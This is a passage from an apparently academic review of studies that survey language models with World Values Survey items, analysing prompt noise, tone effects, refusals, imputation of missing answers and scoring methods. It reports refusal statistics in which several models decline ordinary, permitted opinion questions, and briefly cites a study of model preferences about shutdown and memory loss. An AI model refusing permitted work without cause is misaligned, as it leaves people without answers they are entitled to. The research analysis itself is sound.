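Something is wrong with this figure, though, because the reported prompt noise is too large for the post-materialism index. The index runs from 1 to 3, so the standard deviation of thirty scores can't exceed about 1.02, the value when half are 1 and half are 3. GPT-4o's prompt noise is 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's is 1.04. The noise figures must therefore use some other coding, perhaps the number, from 1 to 4, of the goal the model named first. A switch from "giving people more say" (2) to "protecting freedom of speech" (4) would then count as a move of two points, although both are post-materialist goals and the index would stay the same. The item may be a good deal more stable than its NSR suggests.

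### The least and most stable items

Three of the 120 pairs have no NSR because the model declined to answer. The median NSR for the other 117 is 0.87. The NSR exceeds 1 in 49 of these pairs (42 per cent) and exceeds 2 in 14. The table lists the items from most to least stable by median.

| Item | Between-model spread | Median NSR | Highest NSR | Models above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.36 | 0.00 | 2.55 | 3 of 12 |
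| Respect for authority | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.80 | 4 of 12 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | 2.16 | 0.57 | 2.77 | 3 of 11 |
| Signing a petition | 0.54 | 0.81 | 2.54 | 6 of 12 |
| Happiness | 0.59 | 0.87 | 2.49 | 4 of 12 |
| Importance of God | 1.90 | 0.95 | 3.16 | 5 of 12 |
| Trust in people | 0.44 | 0.96 | 2.14 | 5 of 12 |
| National pride | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 7 of 11 |
| Post-materialism | 0.67 | 1.18 | 2.58 | 6 of 12 |
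| Justifiability of abortion | 1.46 | 1.38 | 5.56 | 6 of 11 |

The autonomy item is stable partly because its scoring ignores seven of the eleven qualities on the list. A model could replace good manners with hard work under every new instruction and still have an NSR of 0.

On the homosexuality question, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave the top answer, 10, every time they answered. (Nguyen and Ahmad add Phi3-Mini to this group, but their own item figures show its answers varying by about 1.5 points.) Because the scale stops at 10, these answers can't show the effect of an instruction that pushes a model toward stronger approval.

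On the same item, by contrast, Nguyen and Ahmad found that 25 of the other 29 instructions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give a different answer than it gave to the standard "average human being" prompt. Its NSR is still only 0.57, partly because answers to this item differ so much between models that the denominator is large.

The count of 25 makes Claude look more erratic than it probably was, because it treats a move from 8 to 9 the same as a move from 1 to 10 and depends on a single reference answer. One passage of the study calls the reference Claude's most common answer, which can't be right. Only five of the thirty answers matched the reference, so it could be the most common only if the other 25 were spread over at least five other values, and the standard deviation would then be well above the reported 1.23. Those 25 answers may agree closely with one another. For example, 25 identical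 answers and five about three points away would give roughly the reported figure. The reference prompt was therefore probably the unusual one, and a researcher who had used only that prompt would have recorded an answer that Claude rarely gives.

### The least and most stable models

The next table gives each model's average position under the standard tone alongside its NSR results. Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position because they declined to answer some items.

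| Model | x (self-expression) | y (secular-rational) | Median NSR | Items above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
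| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

The models that run on developers' servers have a lower median NSR than the open-weight ones, 0.46 against 1.05, but size and access don't predict stability well. GPT-4o is one of the noisier models and the smaller GPT-4o-mini is one of the steadiest, although Nguyen and Ahmad questioned both in the same way. They suggest that GPT-4o may vary its phrasing more, so that their software classifies some of its replies as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

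A low NSR also does not show that a model's position is right. Qwen2.5-3B has the best record in the panel, with no item above 1, yet its position is so high on the vertical axis that it falls off the top of the chart. Nguyen and Ahmad distinguish reliability, which is agreement between repeated measurements, from validity, which is measuring what one claims to measure. A model that always chose the option numbered "1" would be perfectly reliable under all 30 instructions, but its position would not measure values.

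The study never changes the order of the options, their labels or the length of the scale, so the NSR cannot detect the tendencies that Rupprecht and colleagues found in nearly every model they tested. Some of the steadiest models here might look much less steady with the options in reverse order.

### How far tone moves the point

Nguyen and Ahmad also computed each model's position separately for the three tones, averaging over the ten descriptions. Each model's largest shift from the standard tone ranged from 0.11 map units for Qwen2.5-3B to 2.41 for Mistral-7B. On average, both other tones moved models toward the self-expression and secular-rational corner. The blunt tone had the larger vertical effect, raising y by 0.51.

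A shift of 2.4 map units is about the distance from Finland to Taiwan, and several times the distance between neighbouring countries in northern Europe. These comparisons follow from distances that Tao and colleagues published. On their map GPT-4o is 0.20 from Finland and 2.40 from Taiwan, so Finland and Taiwan must be between 2.2 and 2.6 apart. By the same reasoning, Finland and Jordan are between 3.9 and 4.3 apart, Sweden and Norway are at most 0.82 apart, and the Netherlands and Switzerland are at most 0.49 apart.

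But the two maps use different units. Nguyen and Ahmad standardised country averages rather than individual answers, so countries probably lie further apart on their map. If so, 2.4 units on that map would be less than the distance from Finland to Taiwan, though probably still more than the distance between close neighbours.

Comparing models with each other avoids the conversion. Mistral-7B's shift of 2.41 is larger than its distance from GPT-4o (1.69), Phi3-Mini (0.75), Qwen2.5-7B (0.95) and Yi-6B (2.08), and about equal to its distance from GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who used one tone for Mistral-7B and another for the other models could easily change their order.

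A model can shift this far without changing its answer to every question. By the rough estimate made earlier for a map standardised on country averages, one step on the happiness scale moves a model about two units. Mistral's answers varied most on the importance of God, with a prompt noise of 3.74 on a ten-point scale, so they must have jumped between the low and high ends. Mistral also gave a usable answer to that item under only 18 of the 30 instructions, so its averages for the three tones may be based on different sets of descriptions.

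Mistral's shift of 2.4 is also the largest among ten models, each of which had two chances to move. The study's abstract cites this figure, and readers could easily take it for a typical result. The average vertical shift of about half a unit better represents an ordinary model, although models moving in opposite directions would partly cancel out in that average. The vertical shift matters because it is consistent, so researchers who prefer blunt instructions will tend to report that models are more secular than researchers who don't.

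### What the ratio depends on

The claim that noise exceeds signal in 42 per cent of cases depends on several choices in the formula, most importantly the denominator. The denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, is the spread between twelve particular models and contains no information about human cultures. In a panel of near-identical models, noise would exceed signal on almost every item, however consistent each model was. Adding one model with unusual answers would lower the ratio of every other model.

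An early version of the study may show this happening. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B tended to decline the original wording, and the item had a median NSR of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they went back to the survey's own "How important is God in your life?", the median fell to 0.95 and the maximum to 3.16. They trace the difference to AceGPT's refusals, which the paraphrase had hidden. It's not obvious how one model could change the median of twelve by that much, but it could have done so through the ratio's denominator. If AceGPT's average answer moved away from the others under the original wording, the spread grew and every model's ratio fell. Alternatively, several models may have answered the two wordings differently, which would also be a wording effect.

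Readers of a cultural map usually want to know which countries a model resembles, so a model's noise should be compared with the spread between countries. On happiness, the spread is 0.59 between models but only about 0.12 between the seven country averages given earlier. GPT-4o's combined noise on this item is 0.70, which gives an NSR of 1.2 but is nearly six times the spread between those countries. Even if the true spread across the world is 0.25, the noise is almost three times as large. The NSR is therefore far too lenient on happiness, though it may be less so on the importance of God, where countries differ a great deal.

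Other choices make the ratio too strict. Nguyen and Ahmad add seed noise and prompt noise, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. But a higher noise estimate makes a pair's ratio more likely to exceed 1, so the bound is conservative only about declaring a pair reliable. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total. This would lower GPT-4o's ratio on post-materialism from 2.3 to 1.8.

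Prompt noise and seed noise may also overlap. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the open-weight models at temperature 0 when they varied the instructions, so prompt noise for those models contains no random sampling. They describe the three server-based models inconsistently, writing in one passage that these models ran at the providers' default temperatures throughout and in another that every model ran at temperature 0 for the prompt comparison. If the defaults applied, GPT-4o's thirty answers already differ partly by chance, and adding seed noise counts that variation twice. With prompt noise alone, GPT-4o would exceed 1 on one item instead of six, and that item is post-materialism, whose coding is doubtful.

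For the open-weight models, there is a different reason to look at prompt noise separately from seed noise. Their positions in the table come from runs at temperature 0, where the seed makes no difference, but their seed noise comes from runs at temperature 1, so it does not affect the published positions.

| Noise included | Pairs above 1, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| Seed noise plus prompt noise, as published | 49 |
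| Square root of the sum of squares | 37 |
| Prompt noise only | about 14 |

By the narrowest count, wording and tone alone outweigh the differences between models in about one case in eight. This is still a problem because the map needs all ten items, and one unstable item can move a model's point. Eight of the twelve models have at least one such item.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, has a seed noise of 0 on every item because Nguyen and Ahmad queried it at fully deterministic settings, on the grounds that Anthropic's interface has no seed parameter. They say its true NSR could be higher. But they could have measured random variation without a seed by sending the same prompt ten times at an ordinary temperature.

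Finally, the NSR applies to a single answer under a single prompt. Tao et al. and Nguyen and Ahmad both plot averages over ten descriptions, which are normally steadier than the individual answers. A high NSR is a good reason to distrust a position based on one run, but it doesn't show that the plotted points are equally unreliable.

### Whether a change of tone is only a change of wording

Prompt noise is meant to be variation in answers across prompts that ask the same thing. The ten descriptions in the standard tone nearly fit that definition, since "a typical person" and "a typical individual" mean almost the same thing. The other tones do not clearly fit it. A person told to answer "decisively" on a scale from 1 to 10 might reasonably say 10 instead of 8, and few survey researchers would consider that an error.

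The tones may also change whose view the model gives. The standard prompts don't specify whether it should give its own view or estimate what most people would say. Eight of the ten blunt prompts ask for an answer that is "honest", "true", "genuine", "frank" or "candid", and several of the friendly ones ask for honest or genuine thoughts. Those words favour the model's own view. Suppose a model's estimate of the average person's rating for the justifiability of abortion is 5, but its own rating is 9. It could then answer 5 under a standard prompt and 9 under a blunt one, even if both ratings were stable. This would explain the average drift toward the secular and self-expressive corner, but the drift would also appear if blunt prompts simply made answers more extreme.

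The design also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of its three tones from those of its ten descriptions. In the friendly tone, descriptions with the word "average" always come with "Please take a moment", those with "typical" come with "We'd love to hear", and those with neither, apart from the world citizen, come with "Feel free". If "average" and "typical" gave different results in that tone, either the adjective or the invitation could be responsible. Only the standard tone varies the description alone. Tao and colleagues found no systematic pattern across the ten descriptions in their own models, so noise figures for the standard tone might well be lower and would be useful to report separately.

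The tone results remain a practical warning even if the tones are not neutral rewordings, because there is no convention for the tone of a survey prompt and published studies rarely justify their choice. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend that researchers fix the instruction in advance, report results for at least one alternative, and leave items with an NSR above 1 out of any claim about culture. In their data, this exclusion would remove a median of four items per model, and it isn't clear what a map based on the remaining six would mean.

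### Two other studies that varied the prompt

An earlier study, *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024), tested smaller prompt changes on many more questions. It examined which age groups' values language models resemble, and put 249 WVS questions to six models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. It asked each question with eight prompts, which differed more in format than in meaning. For example, one prompt numbered a question as in the original questionnaire and another started again from 1, and one listed an option as "1:Trust completely" and another as "1 represents Trust completely".

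Even these changes led to inconsistent answers on 56.3 per cent of the questions. But the disagreements were often small. On 68.1 per cent of questions, at least six of the eight prompts gave the same answer, and on 95.5 per cent, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. On 45 questions, fewer than four prompts agreed. These questions clustered in certain subjects, including economic equality and sexual freedom.

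The 95.5 per cent is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because an answer passes if it is either the most common option or next to it. On a four-point item, two or three of the four options meet that test, so even random answers would pass more often than not. On a two-option item, such as the trust question on the map, every answer passes, including the opposite of the most common one. A tolerance of one step may be acceptable for a comparison that pools 249 questions, but on a ten-item map a single step can move a model by a unit or more.

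Liu and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1.0, so some of the inconsistency in their 56.3 per cent figure is seed noise. We can't tell how much because they didn't repeat identical prompts. The main advance in Nguyen and Ahmad's design is that it separates seed noise from prompt effects, although there are problems with how they recombine the two.

*Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Rebecca Johnson, tested the effect of rewording WVS questions. Johnson ran the experiments at Google in 2022 on two of the company's early models, LaMDA and PaLM, so the results are mainly of historical interest. She wrote between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each question, such as "How much does family matter in your life?" for "How important is family in your life?", and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options.

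Johnson found that the probabilities sometimes changed with differences that don't affect meaning, such as the capital letter in "God" or the choice between "organisation" and "organization". Negations also made a difference. When she asked LaMDA how important family was, it answered that family was the most important thing in its life. When she asked how important "or not important" it was, LaMDA answered that friends mattered more. These are single replies and prove little, but survey designers add such phrases to make a question more balanced.

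The words used in the answer scale also affected the models' choices. The models were more likely to choose "somewhat important" than "moderately important", and in some cases gave almost no probability to options containing "rather", whatever the question was about. This matters for the map because the second answer to the happiness question is "rather happy" in the WVS version that Johnson used and "quite happy" in the version that Nguyen and Ahmad used. A model that avoids "rather" would have to answer "very happy" or choose from the unhappy half of the scale, for reasons unrelated to happiness.

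Johnson also placed two PaLM models on a version of the map, once using a single wording per item and once averaging over each item's paraphrases. Averaging moved both the larger model (540 billion parameters) and the smaller one (62 billion) about 0.32 units toward more secular and less self-expressive values. That is nearly four times the distance between the two models under single wordings, which was 0.09. These distances can't be compared with Mistral's 2.41, because Johnson's axes have their own scale and she reduced the ten-point items to two options.

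## Refusals and missing answers

Two of the twelve models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested have no position on their map. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B refused the question about national pride. Each coordinate on the map is a weighted sum of ten standardised answers, so if one is missing, the researcher has to substitute a value or leave the model off the map. Gaps like these would hardly matter in a long questionnaire. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 WVS questions to Claude Sonnet 4, got no usable answer to three of them, and compared the model with countries on the other 52.

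Nguyen and Ahmad add that the items most likely to trigger a refusal are also the ones that separate countries most. This is clearly true of homosexuality on the raw scale, where Pourdavood reports national averages from 1.12 to 9.02 out of 10. It is less clear for the group as a whole. Homosexuality, abortion and national pride each correlate at .78 with their axis in the older survey waves, which is about the middle of the ten items and well below the importance of God. Losing one of them therefore probably matters about as much as losing any other item, and the larger problem is that the missing answers are not random.

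### Which questions the models declined

The table shows how many of the 30 instructions produced a usable answer from each of the four models with the most missing answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B answered every item every time.

| Item | AceGPT-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Trust in people | 22 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
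| Respect for authority | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Signing a petition | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Importance of God | 4 | 29 | 18 | 25 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | 15 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Justifiability of abortion | 9 | 0 | 18 | 29 |
| National pride | 0 | 30 | 23 | 25 |
| Post-materialism | 30 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Autonomy | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the refusals to safety training, which teaches models to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects. This explanation fits Llama3.1-8B well, since it declined the two most contested items and answered nearly everything else, but it fits the other models less well. AceGPT-7B gave no usable answer about happiness under 24 instructions. GPT-4o's missing answers are mostly on God and national pride, and it always answered the item on homosexuality. Models may decline the items on God and national pride because they have no personal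 life to report on, but that is equally true of the petition item, which all four models answered.

The language of the questions may also matter. Nguyen and Ahmad used only English, even for AceGPT-7B. An earlier paper, *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024), tested open-weight models on statements in five languages about subjects such as immigration and LGBTQI rights. Refusals differed a lot between models and were more frequent when the statement was in English or translated. AceGPT-7B might therefore have a position on the map if it were questioned in Arabic.

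Newer models also fail to answer some questions. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models 53 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each and without a system prompt. The questions cover similar topics to the WVS, including trust, obedience and adoption by gay couples. The second column gives the refusal rate on 45 of the questions, excluding eight that at least one model never answered.

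| Model | Refused, all 53 questions (%) | Refused, remaining 45 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8 | 0.4 |

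Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 refused less than half as often as GPT-5.2. These figures don't show a single trend, although Nguyen and Ahmad expect refusals to become more common as developers add safety training.

### Refusals, blanks and unreadable text

Both tables count anything that software could not read as a choice, so they mix refusals with formatting failures. If a model declines a few sensitive questions, its rate of missing answers should fall when those questions are removed, as it did for the GPT and Claude models in the second table. The rate for Mistral Medium 3.5 hardly changed, which suggests that many of its missing answers were unreadable replies scattered across the questionnaire.

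Didenko and colleagues counted refusals separately from other missing answers in their own benchmark, which gives models 225 short scenarios with two acceptable options each. Twenty models produced 148,500 replies in English, and 2,658 of them (1.8 per cent) did not choose either option. Only 51 of those were explicit refusals, and the rest were blank or unparseable. Counting every missing answer as a refusal would have overstated refusals about fifty-fold.

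A blank reply can be an unstated refusal, which counts of explicit refusals would miss. Three models from the Russian company Yandex each returned no usable answer on 11 scenarios in all 30 runs. A formatting error would be unlikely to recur that regularly, so a content filter may have removed the text before it reached the researchers.

Scoring rules can also misclassify replies. Pourdavood treated any reply of more than 150 characters as a refusal, which would include a clear answer followed by a long explanation. On a question about belief in Heaven, the software once recorded a refusal as an answer because the text contained the wording of an option. One such error has little effect on results from 55 questions with five runs each. On a map based on only ten items, the entire response to one item could be an answer the model never gave.

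### The same model under different prompts

Pourdavood also tested the effect of the system prompt. The original prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 that it was completing a survey and should select the option that best represented its view, without explanation. With this prompt, the model refused 14.9 per cent of the time. When it received only the question, it refused 44.4 per cent of the time and declined 22 of the 55 questions in all five runs. The additional refusals were mostly on questions about religion and about which groups one would accept as neighbours, and Claude often replied that it had no personal beliefs.

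On the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the system prompt, the two sets of answers had a correlation of .98, and only eight answers changed. The largest change was in the rating of how justifiable prostitution is, which rose from 5 to 7. Pourdavood concludes that the system prompt allows the model to express positions it already holds.

The conclusion is plausible for those 33 questions, but the comparison leaves out the 22 that Claude answered only with the system prompt or not at all. The rise in refusals to 44.4 per cent may also be partly artificial. Removing the system prompt also removed the instruction to be brief, so if the 150-character rule still applied, some of the new "refusals" could be answers that included reasons.

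Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice. For example, the item on homosexuality became a message from a father whose son had just come out as gay. None of Claude's 715 replies to these requests was a refusal. These survey answers are less direct, however, because Pourdavood used the same model to judge which answer each piece of advice implied.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, compared question formats more systematically. In August 2026, Hung made 11,528 calls to eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or the loss of memory. GPT-5.6 answered every question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave valid answers to 63.3 per cent of its calls and refused 18.4 per cent, accounting for about nine in ten of all refusals. The format that drew the most refusals, 8.6 per cent of its 2,400 calls, asked how much of one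 outcome was worth how much of another.

Those totals imply that Claude refused between 60 and 70 per cent of the exchange-rate questions it received, but only about 5 to 7 per cent of the others. This supports Hung's view that a refusal rate depends on both the model and the question format. The questions were about the model's own treatment, so the exact rates don't apply to the WVS.

Llama3.1-8B is a similar case. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had it answer American election-survey questions as 5,441 invented respondents, each with an age, a race, a party and other traits. It answered the question about gay marriage, and most of its answers were in favour. Perhaps a detailed persona made the question look like a prediction about someone else, whereas "an average human being" left the model closer to giving its own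 opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a persona when it answered all ten map items, while Sonnet 4.5 had none when it refused almost a fifth of the European questions.

### How far one refusal can move a point

A researcher who doesn't want to guess a missing answer can calculate the model's position twice, once with the lowest possible answer and once with the highest. The true position, if the model has one, must lie between these two results.

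Suppose a model answers nine items and declines the one on homosexuality. By the rough method used earlier for happiness, the weight of this item on the horizontal axis is

0.78 / (0.81² + 0.56² + 0.77² + 0.78² + 0.86²) ≈ 0.268

Suppose also that national averages on the item have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. These two numbers are illustrative, though they fit the range that Pourdavood reports. Each point on the answer scale then moves x by

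(1 / 2) × 0.268 × 1.81 ≈ 0.243 map units

Finally, let the other nine answers put the model at x = 1.00 if the missing one counts as average.

| Answer assumed for the refused item | x |
|---|---|
| 1, the lowest | 0.27 |
| 4, the average country | 1.00 |
| 5.5, the midpoint of the scale | 1.36 |
| 10, the highest | 2.46 |

The gap between the extremes is 2.2 map units, almost as large as the biggest shift that a change of tone produced in any model. The range also includes the centre of the map, at 0.38, so we can't be sure that this model is on the self-expression side. Standardising against individual people would narrow the range to about 1.5 units if their answers had a standard deviation of 3, but it would also shrink the distances between countries.

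Llama3.1-8B also declined to answer the abortion question, which counts mainly toward the vertical axis. With the same assumed spread, this second refusal leaves y uncertain by about 1.7 units, so the model could be anywhere in a rectangle of 2.2 by 1.7. Some corners are unlikely, at least for human respondents, who rarely give abortion a 1 if they give homosexuality a 10.

The range should include values that no country reaches, because models can reach them. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 10 on homosexuality in every run, above the highest national average, and so did GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. In practice, no country could average 10.

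### Leaving out the item or the model

If a researcher omits the refused item from the sum, the model gets a z-score of 0 on it, which amounts to assuming that it agrees with the average country. In the example, a model that would have answered 10 ends up about 1.5 units too far toward survival values.

The alternative is to drop the item for every model and country and compute new axes from the remaining items. All positions are then comparable with each other, but not with the published map. If Nguyen and Ahmad had removed every item that at least one model declined under all 30 instructions, they would have lost the items on homosexuality, abortion and national pride, leaving only three items on the vertical axis.

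Wightman and colleagues could take this approach because they had many more questions. Even so, removing the eight questions affected some models more than others. The study's alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how close a model's answers are to those of survey respondents. It fell from 0.607 to 0.581 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.632 to 0.608 for DeepSeek V4, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.746 to 0.745). GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 had evidently matched respondents more closely on the removed questions than on the rest. The order of the ten models stayed much the same, which might not happen in a study with only ten questions.

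Nguyen and Ahmad drop models that don't answer, which avoids guessing their answers but limits the results to models that do. They find that every model they could place lies on the self-expression side, but this may not hold for the models they dropped. Excluding AceGPT-7B, the only model in the panel built for Arabic speakers, also removed the best available test of whether training on Arabic text moves a model's answers closer to those of Arab countries.

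Requiring complete data can remove far more data than is missing. Hung's analysis required a score in every cell of a 3,000-cell table, but 158 cells (5.3 per cent) had none. These gaps were concentrated in Claude, Llama and the Llama variant Hermes, and excluding the three models removed 37.5 per cent of the table.

### Filling in a value

Filling in the midpoint of the scale assumes that a model that declines to answer holds a moderate view. If the model would have answered 10 on the homosexuality question, as several other models do, the midpoint in the example puts it 1.1 units too far toward survival values. If it would have answered 1, the error is about as large in the other direction.

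Replacing a missing answer with the scale's midpoint can also place a model far from the average country. On happiness, the midpoint is 2.5, while the seven national averages given earlier have a mean of 1.85, so the model would appear much unhappier than a typical country. This would move it toward survival values by about 1.3 map units if the national averages have a standard deviation of 0.25, and by 2.7 if the standard deviation is 0.12.

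Nguyen and Ahmad used midpoint imputation to roughly estimate AceGPT-7B's position, but warned against relying on the result. With the midpoint filled in for national pride, the model was at about (0.5, 1.5), nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East or North Africa. They remark that even this generous treatment doesn't move it toward Arab values.

That remark relies too heavily on the exercise. If national averages on pride have a standard deviation of 0.3 (another illustrative figure), replacing the midpoint with "very proud" would lower y by about 1.9, toward the traditional end of the map, where Arab countries lie. "Not at all proud" would raise it by the same amount. It is also unclear which value was used, because the paper describes the method both as filling in zero, which on standardised answers means the average country, and as filling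 in the midpoint. The other nine answers are uncertain too, since the one about God comes from only four of the 30 instructions.

Another option is to replace a missing answer with the model's most common answer to the same question. Didenko and colleagues tried this as a check, and it barely changed how well the rankings of models agreed across conditions. But they could fill only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps. The other 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer in any of 30 runs, so there was no answer to copy. The method therefore works only for occasional gaps, not for the consistent refusals that leave a model without a position. It also makes a model look more consistent than it was.

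### Getting an answer after all

Models that give no answer at temperature 0 sometimes answer when asked again at a higher temperature. At temperature 0, AceGPT-7B never answered the question about national pride and Llama3.1-8B never answered the one about homosexuality. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the standard prompt ten times at temperature 1, AceGPT-7B answered five times and Llama3.1-8B three times, though Llama3.1-8B still gave no answer on abortion. An apparently absolute refusal can therefore be a reply that is only somewhat more probable than an answer but that greedy decoding picks every time.

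The recovered answers vary in consistency. Llama3.1-8B's three answers were within about two points of each other on the ten-point scale. AceGPT-7B's five answers on pride spanned at least two of the three steps on that question's scale, and its five on the importance of God must have included values near both ends. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more consistent. It refused 13 of Pourdavood's questions at least once but answered ten of those in other runs, and it gave the same answer every time to most questions that it validly answered in several runs.

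This approach assumes that the answers a model gives resemble the ones it would have given had it not refused. The assumption could fail if training discourages some answers more than others. If a model tends to refuse when it would otherwise answer that abortion is wrong, but not when it would answer that abortion is acceptable, its average answer will be too permissive.

Researchers who reword a question assume that the new version measures the same thing. The paraphrase that hid AceGPT-7B's refusals on the God item also raised that item's measured noise. When Nguyen and Ahmad restored the survey's wording, the abortion item became the least reliable instead. They conclude that a convenient paraphrase can move a problem from one item to another without solving it.

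Chapala and colleagues show that rewording can also change the answers. They asked what "this respondent" would think instead of asking the model directly, and made some questions and options more neutral. They then measured how far each model differed from real respondents in favouring the socially approved answer. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, the average difference shrank by 0.065 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini, but grew by 0.043 for Llama-3.1-70B. Only the change for Llama-3.1-8B was clear enough to expect on other questions. A third-person question may well avoid a refusal, but it would change whose view the model is giving on the map, and the direction of the error would depend on the model.

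Researchers can also require an answer, as the survey instruction in Pourdavood's study did, but this assumes that the model has a view to give. An early check on GPT-4, which Didenko and colleagues describe, suggests that it does not always have one. The check used CDEval, a benchmark of two-option scenarios. Its creators let GPT-4 reply freely to six scenarios, and five of the replies favoured neither option. A forced choice would have turned each of those five replies into a preference. If a model has no real leaning, a habit such as choosing the last option may decide the answer, so the bias can go in either direction and may change when the list is reversed.

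Gentler pressure can also change a model's answers. Chapala and colleagues added a preamble that promised not to judge the answers and asked for sincerity, as surveys on sensitive subjects often do. With GPT-4.1-mini, the preamble widened the gap between the model's answers and those of real respondents by 0.065. The approved answer was usually also the more progressive one, so a similar preamble might push a model toward self-expression values on the map.

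A model pressed for an answer may comply without giving a meaningful one. In Hung's exchange-rate format, every answer from Claude that the software could score was exactly zero. Claude may have judged that no trade was acceptable, or it may have been declining while following the instructions. Reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the options avoids refusals in the text, but what those probabilities represent is a separate question.

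### When people do not answer

People also skip questions. Surveys such as the WVS record "don't know" and "no answer" separately from the points on the scale, and analysts normally leave those cases out of the average. Chapala and colleagues do this item by item with the American election survey, so a person who skips one question still counts on the others. This excluded between 0.3 and 13.7 per cent of respondents, depending on the item.

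A country therefore keeps its position when some of its people decline to answer. The average could still be wrong if those who skip a question differ from those who answer it, but the possible error is limited. In the European survey, people most often skipped the question about where they stand between left and right on a scale from 0 to 10, and 14.9 per cent gave no answer. The average would be about 1.5 points higher if all of them had chosen 10 than if all had chosen 0.

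For a model that sometimes answers, the same calculation usually gives a wider range. Mistral-7B had no usable answer about God under 12 of the 30 instructions, or 40 per cent, so its average could differ by 3.6 points between the two extremes. Nguyen and Ahmad nonetheless plot Mistral-7B as an ordinary point. They leave out any country that has no data for an item, as they leave out AceGPT-7B, and this is the main reason they have 88 countries while Tao and colleagues have 107.

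People and models seem to avoid some of the same questions. Four of the eight questions that Wightman and colleagues removed were the four that people skipped most, including the left–right scale and a question about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The usual prompts for the map don't include "don't know" as an option, so a model that would have chosen it has to pick a substantive answer or disobey the instruction. Some of what researchers count as refusal may therefore be uncertainty.

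### Whether declining is an answer

Some refusals are more consistent than most answers. Llama3.1-8B declined the abortion question under every instruction and every seed, while other models changed their ratings with the tone of the prompt. The refusal also shows how the model responds when a user asks for its opinion on abortion, which for many purposes matters more than a number from 1 to 10. On this view, replacing the refusal with a midpoint, or pressing the model until it gives a rating, produces a worse measurement than the refusal itself.

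The cultural map can't represent a refusal. Its axes come from the answers of people who chose an option, and neither axis measures declining to choose. People who decline have no point of their own on the map either. A refusal also doesn't show which option the model would otherwise favour, so it isn't evidence for or against a position near Finland.

I think both arguments are right, and that studies should therefore report refusals separately, by item and prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad publish such a breakdown, but it combines refusals with replies their software couldn't read. Separating the two would show whether a model with no recorded position had declined to take one or had answered in the wrong format.

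## Log-probabilities, sampling and other ways of reading an answer

Two researchers can ask a model the same survey question in the same words and record different answers. One might take the number the model writes, while the other averages the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The second method, log-probability scoring, avoids unreadable replies and produces a score even when the model would have declined to answer. Researchers disagree about how much such a score means, and they can't get the probabilities for many recent models.

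### Six ways to read an answer

| Method | What the researcher does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Sends the prompt once at temperature 0 | One option |
| Sampled answers | Sends the same prompt many times at a higher temperature and counts the replies | A share for each option |
| Reasoning first | Asks for a justification followed by a score, and records only the score | One option, or shares if repeated |
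| First-token probability | Reads how probable "1", "2" and so on are as the first token of the reply | A probability for each option |
| Whole-option probability | Computes how probable the full text of each option is as a reply | A probability for each option |
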